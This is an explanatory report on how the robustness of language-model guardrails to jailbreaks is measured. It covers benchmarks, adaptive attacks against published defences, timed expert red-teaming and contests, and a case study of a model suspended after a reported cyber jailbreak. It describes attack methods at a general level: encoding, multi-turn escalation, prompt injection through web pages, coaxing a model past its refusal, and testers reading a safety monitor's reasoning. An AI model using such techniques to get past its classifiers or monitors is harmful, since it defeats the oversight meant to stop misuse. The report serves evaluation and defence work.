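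MLCommons does consider the judges stable enough for grading. Each model gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing its unsafe rate with that of a reference model. The comparison reduces the effect of judging errors that affect every model equally, but it does not help if the judges make more errors on one model's replies because of their length or format.

The labelled set also has no examples of two of the 12 jailbreaks, which MLCommons added later. Nobody has measured how well the judges handle those two.

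### Keeping the attacks secret

MLCommons publishes its classification of jailbreaks, its scoring rules and its judges' error rates, but not which jailbreaks it used, the prompts it made with them, its code or the identity of its judges.

One reason for secrecy is that a published set of working jailbreaks would help attackers, especially against open-weight models, which developers cannot patch after release. The other is overfitting, in which developers raise their scores by training against the known attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a similar reason.

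MLCommons (2026) supports the second argument with BenchRisk, a framework that rates how benchmarks can fail. Across 26 AI benchmarks, the median longevity score was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but several BenchRisk authors also worked on the jailbreak benchmark. The score of 75 is also for AILuminate, which has a private test set, whereas the plain prompts in version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark come from the public practice set, so a developer could have trained on them. Training that taught a model to refuse only the plain versions would widen the Resilience Gap.

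Because the test is secret, outsiders cannot check it. They cannot tell whether the encoding attacks did badly because models resist encoding or because MLCommons picked weak examples. This matters because MLCommons could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. MLCommons suggests reasons such as newer models and different definitions of success, but outsiders cannot rule out a mistake in the code. By contrast, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are public benchmarks that anyone can rerun.

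MLCommons keeps the attacks, prompts, replies, human labels and scores, and lets only authorised auditors and researchers examine them, under restrictions. The only such review it describes so far is a check of the attack code by one of its member organisations. That check could catch programming errors, but it is weaker than an audit by someone with no stake in the results. For example, one of the paper's authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's.

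MLCommons also withholds each model's results for individual hazards because it cannot yet give them proper margins of error. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that these results would be valuable to organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and it expects to release them in future. For weapons, it expects to publish only results pooled across models.

A company can use both kinds of benchmark. Public attacks can go in its own regression suite, where engineers need to see exactly which prompt failed, and a secret benchmark can test whether its fixes work on attacks it has not seen.

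### What changed between versions

MLCommons has published results twice.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | October 2026 |
| Text models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Plain prompts | 1,200 | 264 |
| Hazard categories | 12 | 11 |
| Unsafe, plain | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe, jailbreak | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Unsafe replies that judges missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
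| Safe replies that judges flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |

Version 0.5 was a draft to test whether the method worked. All 39 models were less safe under attack, and 35 received a lower grade. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* promised version 1.0 for early 2026. In February 2026, MLCommons instead released version 0.7, which had no test results. MLCommons (2026) described it as "not a Benchmark release".

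Version 0.7 was a system for classifying jailbreaks by how they work, with four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Each jailbreak belongs to exactly one mechanism. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that without such a system, a model can appear to improve because the mix of attacks has changed. If one round contains mostly role-play and the next mostly encoding, the attack success rate will probably fall even if the model is the same.

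Maple and colleagues held back their results because the judges' average accuracy could hide blind spots for particular kinds of attack. They expected the next version to measure the judges' reliability separately for each attack family. The version 1.0 paper still gives only overall error rates. Its judges also had a higher false-alarm rate than the version 0.5 judge, whose accuracy Goel and colleagues had called too low for a version 1.0. The rates come from different sets of labelled replies, so the new judges may not be worse, but the figures do not show the planned improvement.

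The Resilience Gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.6 in version 1.0, but the models, prompts, attacks and judges all changed between versions, so the fall does not show that models became harder to jailbreak. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had almost the same average gap as the 39 models in version 0.5. Much of the fall may therefore come from adding large models whose scores barely changed under attack.

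The results for individual hazards changed even more. Without jailbreaks, the share of unsafe replies about violent crimes fell from 24.8% in version 0.5, the third-worst result, to 1.56% in version 1.0, the best. The share for hate rose from 11.1%, the best result, to 17.71%. Different prompts explain such a reversal more easily than a change in the models would. In both versions, though, sexual content had the highest rate of unsafe replies without jailbreaks, and jailbreaks raised that rate unusually little.

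Models tested on the same version of the benchmark faced the same prompts, attacks and judges, so their overall results are broadly comparable. Their grades need more careful interpretation, because they are measured against the second-best of the smaller models on plain prompts. There are only three smaller models, so adding another could change the reference and therefore every model's grade.

MLCommons could connect two versions of the benchmark by running some of the same models on both. Outsiders cannot do this, because the attacks are secret and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for that version, does not name the models.

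The problem will recur as MLCommons replaces old prompts. It plans to retire AILuminate prompts that no longer distinguish between models, and to check after each change that the set still has the right balance of topics and difficulty. It is adopting methods from standardised testing, where examiners estimate how hard each question is to compare people who took different tests. This could keep scores comparable if the difficulty estimates still hold for new models.

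### What the benchmark leaves out

Version 1.0 covers only single text messages. It excludes images, software tools and conversations in which an attacker builds up to a request over several turns. Results from single messages can be a poor guide to longer conversations. When Conley and Chang moved from single-turn to multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro. On Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate fell by almost 35 percentage points.

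The benchmark also leaves out closed models, including the leading products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, partly to keep its prompts secret. To test these models, MLCommons would have to send its private prompts to the companies' servers, where it could not control who kept them. Some companies' terms may also forbid such tests. MLCommons plans to include closed systems in later versions. For AILuminate, it already describes agreements under which providers authorise test prompts that would normally trigger their abuse detection.

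The eight systems in version 1.0 are individual models. MLCommons can also run the benchmark on complete services, and expects those with additional guardrails to do better.

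## Tests by experts and by attackers that adapt

A developer can patch a guardrail against just the attacks in a known suite and no others, but a determined attacker who fails with one technique will try another. Static attacks, even secret ones like those of MLCommons, cannot adapt to a new defence. Testing how well a guardrail withstands a persistent attacker therefore requires attackers who change their approach.

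### Twelve published defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference it makes when attackers adapt to a defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Such papers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose search program that nobody has adapted to it.

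The researchers used three kinds of attack program and a public contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence they chose the attack they expected to do best, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because a program that optimises against an automated judge can find attacks that fool the judge without getting past the guardrail.

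| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack programs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% on three, 71% on the fourth |
| Secret checks (2) | Hide a test that the attacker does not know about | 76% to 95% on one, every case on the other |

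Three of the defences allow a direct comparison between static and adaptive attacks. The static attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two prompting defences and 2% of the time against one of the trained models. An adaptive search succeeded at least 95% of the time against all three.

The training results matter most for regression suites, because a developer who trains a model on every jailbreak in its suite is using the same method. Nasr and colleagues found that such training gave almost no protection against new attacks. They compare this result with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks throughout training did help there, but it protected only against the kinds of attack included.

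On a subset of the defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants as a group succeeded every time. This shows that a developer who tests only with a program will miss attacks that people can find. It doesn't show that a typical contestant is better than the program, since hundreds of people were trying.

Most of these results do not bear directly on jailbreaks, because only two of the 12 defences mainly target them. Most of the others target prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The search program also received the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. But against one of the secret checks, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check, compared with 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

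Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence at all, and deliberately left aside how much work it would take. The amount of work matters a great deal to a developer, because a guardrail that holds off a skilled attacker for weeks is far more useful than one that lasts ten minutes, though both would fail this kind of test.

### The UK institute's repeated tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports how long its experts take to break a model's guardrails. Its red team poses as attackers and looks for a universal jailbreak. The team tells the company what it found, the company changes its guardrails, and the team attacks again. The institute has no power to demand a fix, so the process depends on the companies' cooperation.

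The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for help with a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used their own program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied.

The best-known result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to comply with biological misuse requests using a publicly known jailbreak, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the institute's red team, Xander Davies (2025) called this real progress but said the team had jailbroken every model it had tested.

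Davies attributes the improvement more to companies' investment in guardrails, such as separate classifiers and extra training, than to smarter models. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in the models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Greater ability can help the attacker if the model can process a language or encoding that its monitoring classifier cannot.

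Progress has also been uneven. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 30 minutes on one company's recent model and about five hours on another's.

This tenfold gap between companies makes the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours harder to interpret. The institute does not name the two systems or say whether one company made both. If different companies made them, part of the increase may reflect how much each company spent on guardrails rather than changes over the six months.

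OpenAI has since published results from the institute's tests of two of its 2026 models in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

| System | Domain | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes, using a known attack |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours, using a new attack |
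| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, over several rounds |

The jailbreak that the institute found for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its guardrails, but the institute couldn't check whether the final setup worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

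OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The institute's result is compatible with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, resisted all of FAR.AI's static attacks. FAR.AI showed that many combinations of public techniques no longer worked, but the institute's skilled testers, who had inside information, could still find an attack that did.

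### What expert time can and cannot measure

Attack success rate measures how often an attack works once someone has found it, and expert time measures how hard it was to find. The final jailbreaks performed similarly on the two unnamed systems, so the systems would have looked about equally weak by success rate. Only the time needed to find the jailbreaks showed that one system was much better defended.

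Delaying misuse is also a more realistic goal for a guardrail than preventing it entirely. The UK AI Security Institute does not expect guardrails to prevent all misuse, partly because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. It argues that strong guardrails on the most capable systems can delay misuse while governments and others prepare for it.

Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". One problem is that times vary by chance. Suppose testers are equally likely to find a jailbreak in every minute of trying. If they attack two equally strong guardrails once each, the probability that one takes at least *r* times as long as the other is 2 / (1 + *r*). A gap of at least tenfold would arise about 18% of the time, and one of at least 40-fold about 5%. On this simple model, the difference between 30 minutes and five hours could easily be luck if each figure came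 from a single attempt, though the difference between 10 minutes and seven hours is harder to explain by luck.

Those last two figures also measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes were spent only on finding and applying a jailbreak that somebody else had already invented, while the seven hours include the invention. Part of the gap therefore exists because the second system had blocked the public attacks the experts knew.

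Counts of expert hours also leave out computing time. In the session that The New York Times described, a program sent most of the prompts. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool may need fewer hours than before, even if the guardrail is just as strong.

The experts also get better. Davies says his team has responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. If the team needs six hours to break a new model and also needed six to break last year's, the new guardrail is probably stronger, because the team is now more skilled.

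Retesting an old model corrects for this when the attacker is a program, but a human tester who has already broken the old model remembers how. The comparison would need new testers of similar skill who had never worked with that model, and few people have that skill.

The institute had access that real attackers don't, and this may distort the figures more than anything else. For GPT-5.6, it could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of the policy the monitor enforced, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In other tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company also supplied models with some guardrails removed and switched off certain protections so that the institute could attack the rest separately.

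Such access helps a developer because the testers find more weaknesses in the time they have. It also makes the hours a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. An equally skilled outsider would probably take longer, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. But a public product faces many attackers at once, and once one succeeds, the rest can copy the method.

A time in hours is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers record who did the work, what tools and access they had, which requests the jailbreak had to work on, and whether they started from a known attack. The published figures come with only some of these details. The institute also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot tell how typical those figures are.

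### Contests

An open contest is one way to address the shortage of testers. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for leading AI developers, has run one called the Arena since September 2024. Participants win prize money by getting models to break their rules. The company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest competition so far. That competition offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and added new scenarios each week until 2 November.

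Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that contestants in the first competition broke models from every company. They often broke Chinese open-weight models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

Contests bring in people a company would be unlikely to hire. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. A contest with thousands of participants also covers more approaches than a small team whose members have worked together for years and may share the same habits.

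Contest results are hard to compare over time, however. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people now have both the ability and the desire to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an AI agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's community of about 15,000 has not shrunk, but he said keeping it engaged had taken a lot of work. If contestants find fewer successful attacks next year, the models may be more resistant, or the best contestants may have lost interest.

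The relaunched contest also differs in testing prompt injection through web pages and forums that an agent reads, rather than jailbreaks by the user. A model could improve at one without improving at the other, so the new contest can't extend the 2024 jailbreak results.

Organisers can make contests more comparable by saving the attacks. To compare ability and robustness, the UK AI Security Institute took selected attacks from its contest with Gray Swan and measured their average success rate on each model. Replaying these attacks is a static test, even though the contestants adapted when they wrote them.

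### OpenAI's automated attack programme

OpenAI also automates its attacks, because people cannot attack a product around the clock. It used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, or about 80 years of work for a single Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI planned to continue the automated attacks throughout the model's deployment.

OpenAI measured how dangerous a jailbreak was by using it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can require hundreds of steps with software tools. The attacker has to get past the guardrails throughout a task, and the model must still be able to complete it. This is a stricter test than checking whether one reply contains something harmful.

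| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, blocking turned on | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The second row shows that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The guardrails stopped most of the attack even before the fixes. But the final 0% applies only to this one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the fixes. The UK institute kept finding other jailbreaks in every round, as one would expect from the objection to fixed suites.

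Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month before launch, and OpenAI addressed everything they found. Several of these testers had worked on earlier launches and already understood OpenAI's rules and guardrails, which saved time. Like the UK institute, they had access that ordinary attackers lack.

Even so, OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and it aims to make them hard to find. Its cyber guardrails appear to have had the most room for improvement. OpenAI reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.

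For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to resist attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of attacks can exaggerate an improvement like this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a static test whose prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. OpenAI says it therefore expected those earlier models to do worse. A new model could do better on such a set simply because its weaknesses are different. As a partial check on overfitting, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to train Astra, but these prompts also targeted the older models.

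A second test used attackers that adapted over several turns, which is fairer to the older models because the attacker responds to whichever model it faces. OpenAI had also kept these attackers out of Astra's training. It counted Astra as successful only if the model resisted every attack in a given number of attempts, which gets harder as the number grows. Astra still did better than earlier models, and this is stronger evidence of a real improvement than its refusal rate on old attacks.

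OpenAI also uses GPT-Red, its main automated attacker, in training, where it produces new attacks and the model learns to resist them. This resembles the method that worked in image recognition more than training on a fixed list does. On one set of prompt-injection tests, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But those tests also used GPT-Red, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker with a very different approach.

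### Why testers still need fixed suites

Fixed suites are still useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes using both kinds of test on Astra, with regression tests to check whether jailbreaks from previous rounds still failed and new automated attacks to look for ones that nobody had found yet.

A fixed suite costs little to run and can save expert time. The 10-minute jailbreak in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison was already public, so the company could have found it by replaying stored prompts and left its experts free to look for new ones. The jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also public. The institute found that some recent systems remain vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, so replaying known ones is still useful.

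Fixed suites also make it easier to explain a change in results. If the same prompts, judge and settings give a clearly different result after an update, the system has probably changed. When an adaptive test gives a different result, the attacker may have found a better strategy, or a human tester may have performed unusually well. But adaptive tests can find weaknesses that the suite doesn't cover.

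The tests therefore answer different questions:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Do jailbreaks that the developer fixed still fail? | Regression suite |
| Can a program find a new jailbreak within a set budget? | Automated adaptive attack |
| How much skilled work does a new jailbreak take? | Timed expert test |
| Can outsiders find approaches that the usual testers missed? | Open contest |

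Findings from one kind of test can also improve the next round of another. A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to invent may take only minutes to replay, so a developer can add it to the regression suite and rerun it after every later change.

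## The suspension and repair of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch because of one reported jailbreak. The company retrained a classifier to block the technique and brought the model back on 1 July. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, including the assessment of how serious the jailbreak was.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong guardrails. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

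In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's guardrails. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the guardrails. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had nevertheless said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

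The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script that called Fable 5 repeatedly to see when it would stop working, and he lost access at 9:59 pm.

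This appears to be the first time Washington has forced a commercial AI product offline, Stan (2026) reported the next day in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

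The government's reasons are known mainly secondhand. Anthropic said that the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its guardrails.

Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued the order. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and hosts its models.

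In *One jailbreak made headlines*, 0DIN, an AI bug bounty programme that Mozilla started, instead blames a jailbreak that the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator had published a few days earlier. This is probably wrong, since Anthropic and the Journal both trace the order to Amazon's report.

The report alarmed officials, probably because anyone who got past all of Fable 5's guardrails would have the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. When the order went out, officials may not have known how many of the guardrails Amazon's technique could bypass.

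Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all releases of leading models. The evidence supports this second claim. The UK institute's red team had jailbroken every model it had tested by late 2025, so all of them would have failed a rule against any jailbreak.

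This argument is weaker against a short suspension while experts find out what a jailbreak can do. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set out in law, transparent, and based on technical facts. An order issued without reasons doesn't meet that standard, even if the concern behind it was reasonable.

### How the safety margin works

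Amazon's finding is hard to assess without knowing what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to block. Much security work is dual use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list dividing cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
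| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, responding to attacks | Allow, though the classifiers block some by mistake |

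The safety margin consists of the requests in the bottom two rows that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic accepts this margin so that the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests.

In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million coding requests, of which 100 are harmful. On a lenient setting, the classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. On a strict setting, it catches 99 and blocks 5%, or about 50,000. The strict setting stops four more harmful requests but wrongly blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage those four requests could do.

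Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because it wanted to offer the model's other abilities widely without offering its hacking skills. Many users complained that the guardrails blocked too much.

The margin also affects how Anthropic classifies jailbreaks. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets an answer that the classifiers would normally block, but the request is within the safety margin or only ambiguously harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic usually considers it low to moderate in severity because the attacker cannot do much else with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

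These definitions leave open how many behaviours make a jailbreak universal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic and its partners want to agree on a standard definition.

Because of the margin, a blocked request is not necessarily dangerous. A team that counts every normally blocked request as harmful will record a successful attack each time it gets help with a routine security check. Its attack success rate could then be high even if the guardrails against ransomware never failed. Recording the category of each successful request would avoid this problem.

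### How serious Amazon's finding was

According to Anthropic, the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos 5 and that the work was routine defence.

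This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything dangerous, but weaker evidence about what others could have produced with the technique. If a codebase contains only flaws that a small model can find, a far stronger model will do no better on it. A more informative test would apply the same prompts to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether Fable 5's classifiers intervened.

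The exploit is also hard to classify as minor. Anthropic lists exploit writing as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's classifiers should block, so judged by the kind of request, the guardrail failed. The failure was minor only because an attacker could have got the same code from Haiku 4.5.

At least one outside expert, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, agreed with Anthropic after reading the report, which the company had shared with her. She said that Anthropic was not paying her. In remarks quoted by Willison, she argued that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests", and that developers could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison thought that non-technical officials had heard for months about the unique dangers of models that can carry out cyberattacks, and now seemed ready to ban any model that helps people secure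 their code.

### The earlier dispute over Pliny's jailbreak

Shortly after launch, and before the government's order, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny described using several AI agents to prompt the model and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published the model's supposed system prompt.

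Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The classifiers run separately from the model, so persuading the model to continue does not disable them. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

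Some of the disagreement is about what "guardrail" and "jailbreak" mean. Refusal training is also a guardrail, and Pliny seems to have got past it, but not necessarily past the classifiers behind it. That counts as a jailbreak if the answers gave harmful help, but a few screenshots are poor evidence either way. The service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could explain the answers that Fable 5 had not written. Anyone testing Fable 5 therefore needs to record which model replied.

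Anthropic's answer is more convincing for subjects that its classifiers cover. SecurityWeek lists cybersecurity and biology, including biological and chemical weapons, as areas where the service switches to the weaker model, but it does not list psychological manipulation. If no classifier covers a subject, an attacker may only need to get past the model's refusal.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, took the opposite view from Anthropic and wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". That is true if a bypass means any answer that the guardrails should have stopped. It would mislead readers who took it to mean that anyone could now use Fable 5 as if it were Mythos 5, because neither Amazon's report nor Pliny's screenshots showed that.

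0DIN had meanwhile run its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Anthropic models. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These results are better evidence of how Fable 5 compared with its predecessors than either of the disputed jailbreaks, but the figure of 11 is a minimum because the suspension cut the tests short. The catalogue may also favour newer models. If many of the jailbreaks were collected because they worked on older models, those models would be bound to do badly.

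In July, Pliny said he was withholding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had written on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered one for Fable 5. While a technique is secret, outsiders cannot confirm that it works, and a developer cannot add it to a regression suite.

### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

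According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help someone carry out an attack.

The announcement does not give the number of attempts behind this figure or describe how much the prompts varied. Both matter to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the classifier always blocks some prompts and always misses others, repeating a blocked prompt would not help, and the attacker would have to find one it misses.

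The figure also does not cover variants. An attacker might spread the same request over several messages, disguise the code or give a different reason for wanting the flaws found. The classifier has probably learned something about the behaviour itself, beyond Amazon's wording, because Anthropic said that it would block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A filter that matched only a few known prompts would be unlikely to do that.

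That is far from showing that the repair stops new attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained on a fixed set of attacks had almost no protection against new ones, and that attackers could beat most of the filters tested. A useful check would replay Amazon's prompts, then try rewritten versions with the same aim, and finally give the model ordinary debugging tasks. If the rewritten versions succeeded, Anthropic would have fixed only one form of the attack. If the debugging tasks failed much more often than before, the repair would have worked mostly by blocking a wider margin of harmless requests.

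Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the guardrails before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment supports Anthropic's view that the original guardrails were good, but gives little indication of how much the new classifier improved them.

The fallback also limits what the repair can achieve, because the service sends requests blocked by the new classifier to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers got could still ask Opus 4.8 for it, directly or through the fallback. The repair can therefore help mainly by keeping people from using the technique to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

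### The cost in false refusals

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier would block. An outside test from June shows one way to find out. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 harmless multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a public collection. If Fable 5 blocks a question that Opus 4.8 answers, the classifier is probably the reason.

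Running the same questions before and after 1 July would have shown whether false refusals had become more common. It would probably have understated the change, because people debugging software were most likely to notice it. Real coding tasks would have been a better test. According to the outside study, its rates may change if Anthropic adjusts the classifier.

Anthropic changed the margin again. In August it loosened the biology classifier, and by September the cybersecurity guardrails on Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Comparing results from different months therefore requires care, even for the same model. AI4I published its first Fable 5 results in June, when the public had used only the original cyber classifier. FAR.AI tested the model in July, probably with the new classifier, and found no universal jailbreak.

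### Reporting jailbreaks and checking that they stay fixed

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 there. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

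The programme covers only part of the problem. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not address fraud, or social engineering that involves no malware. Anthropic publishes its models' system prompts and does not treat extracting them as a security risk, so that part of Pliny's post would not have counted as a finding.

Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new guardrails so that officials can test them independently. Officials will get earlier pre-release access to models that advance national-security abilities, and to those models' guardrails. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI is similarly working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

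But reporting a jailbreak is useful only if the fix lasts. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), drawing on an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market listing, he retried one, which he calls Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his reports.

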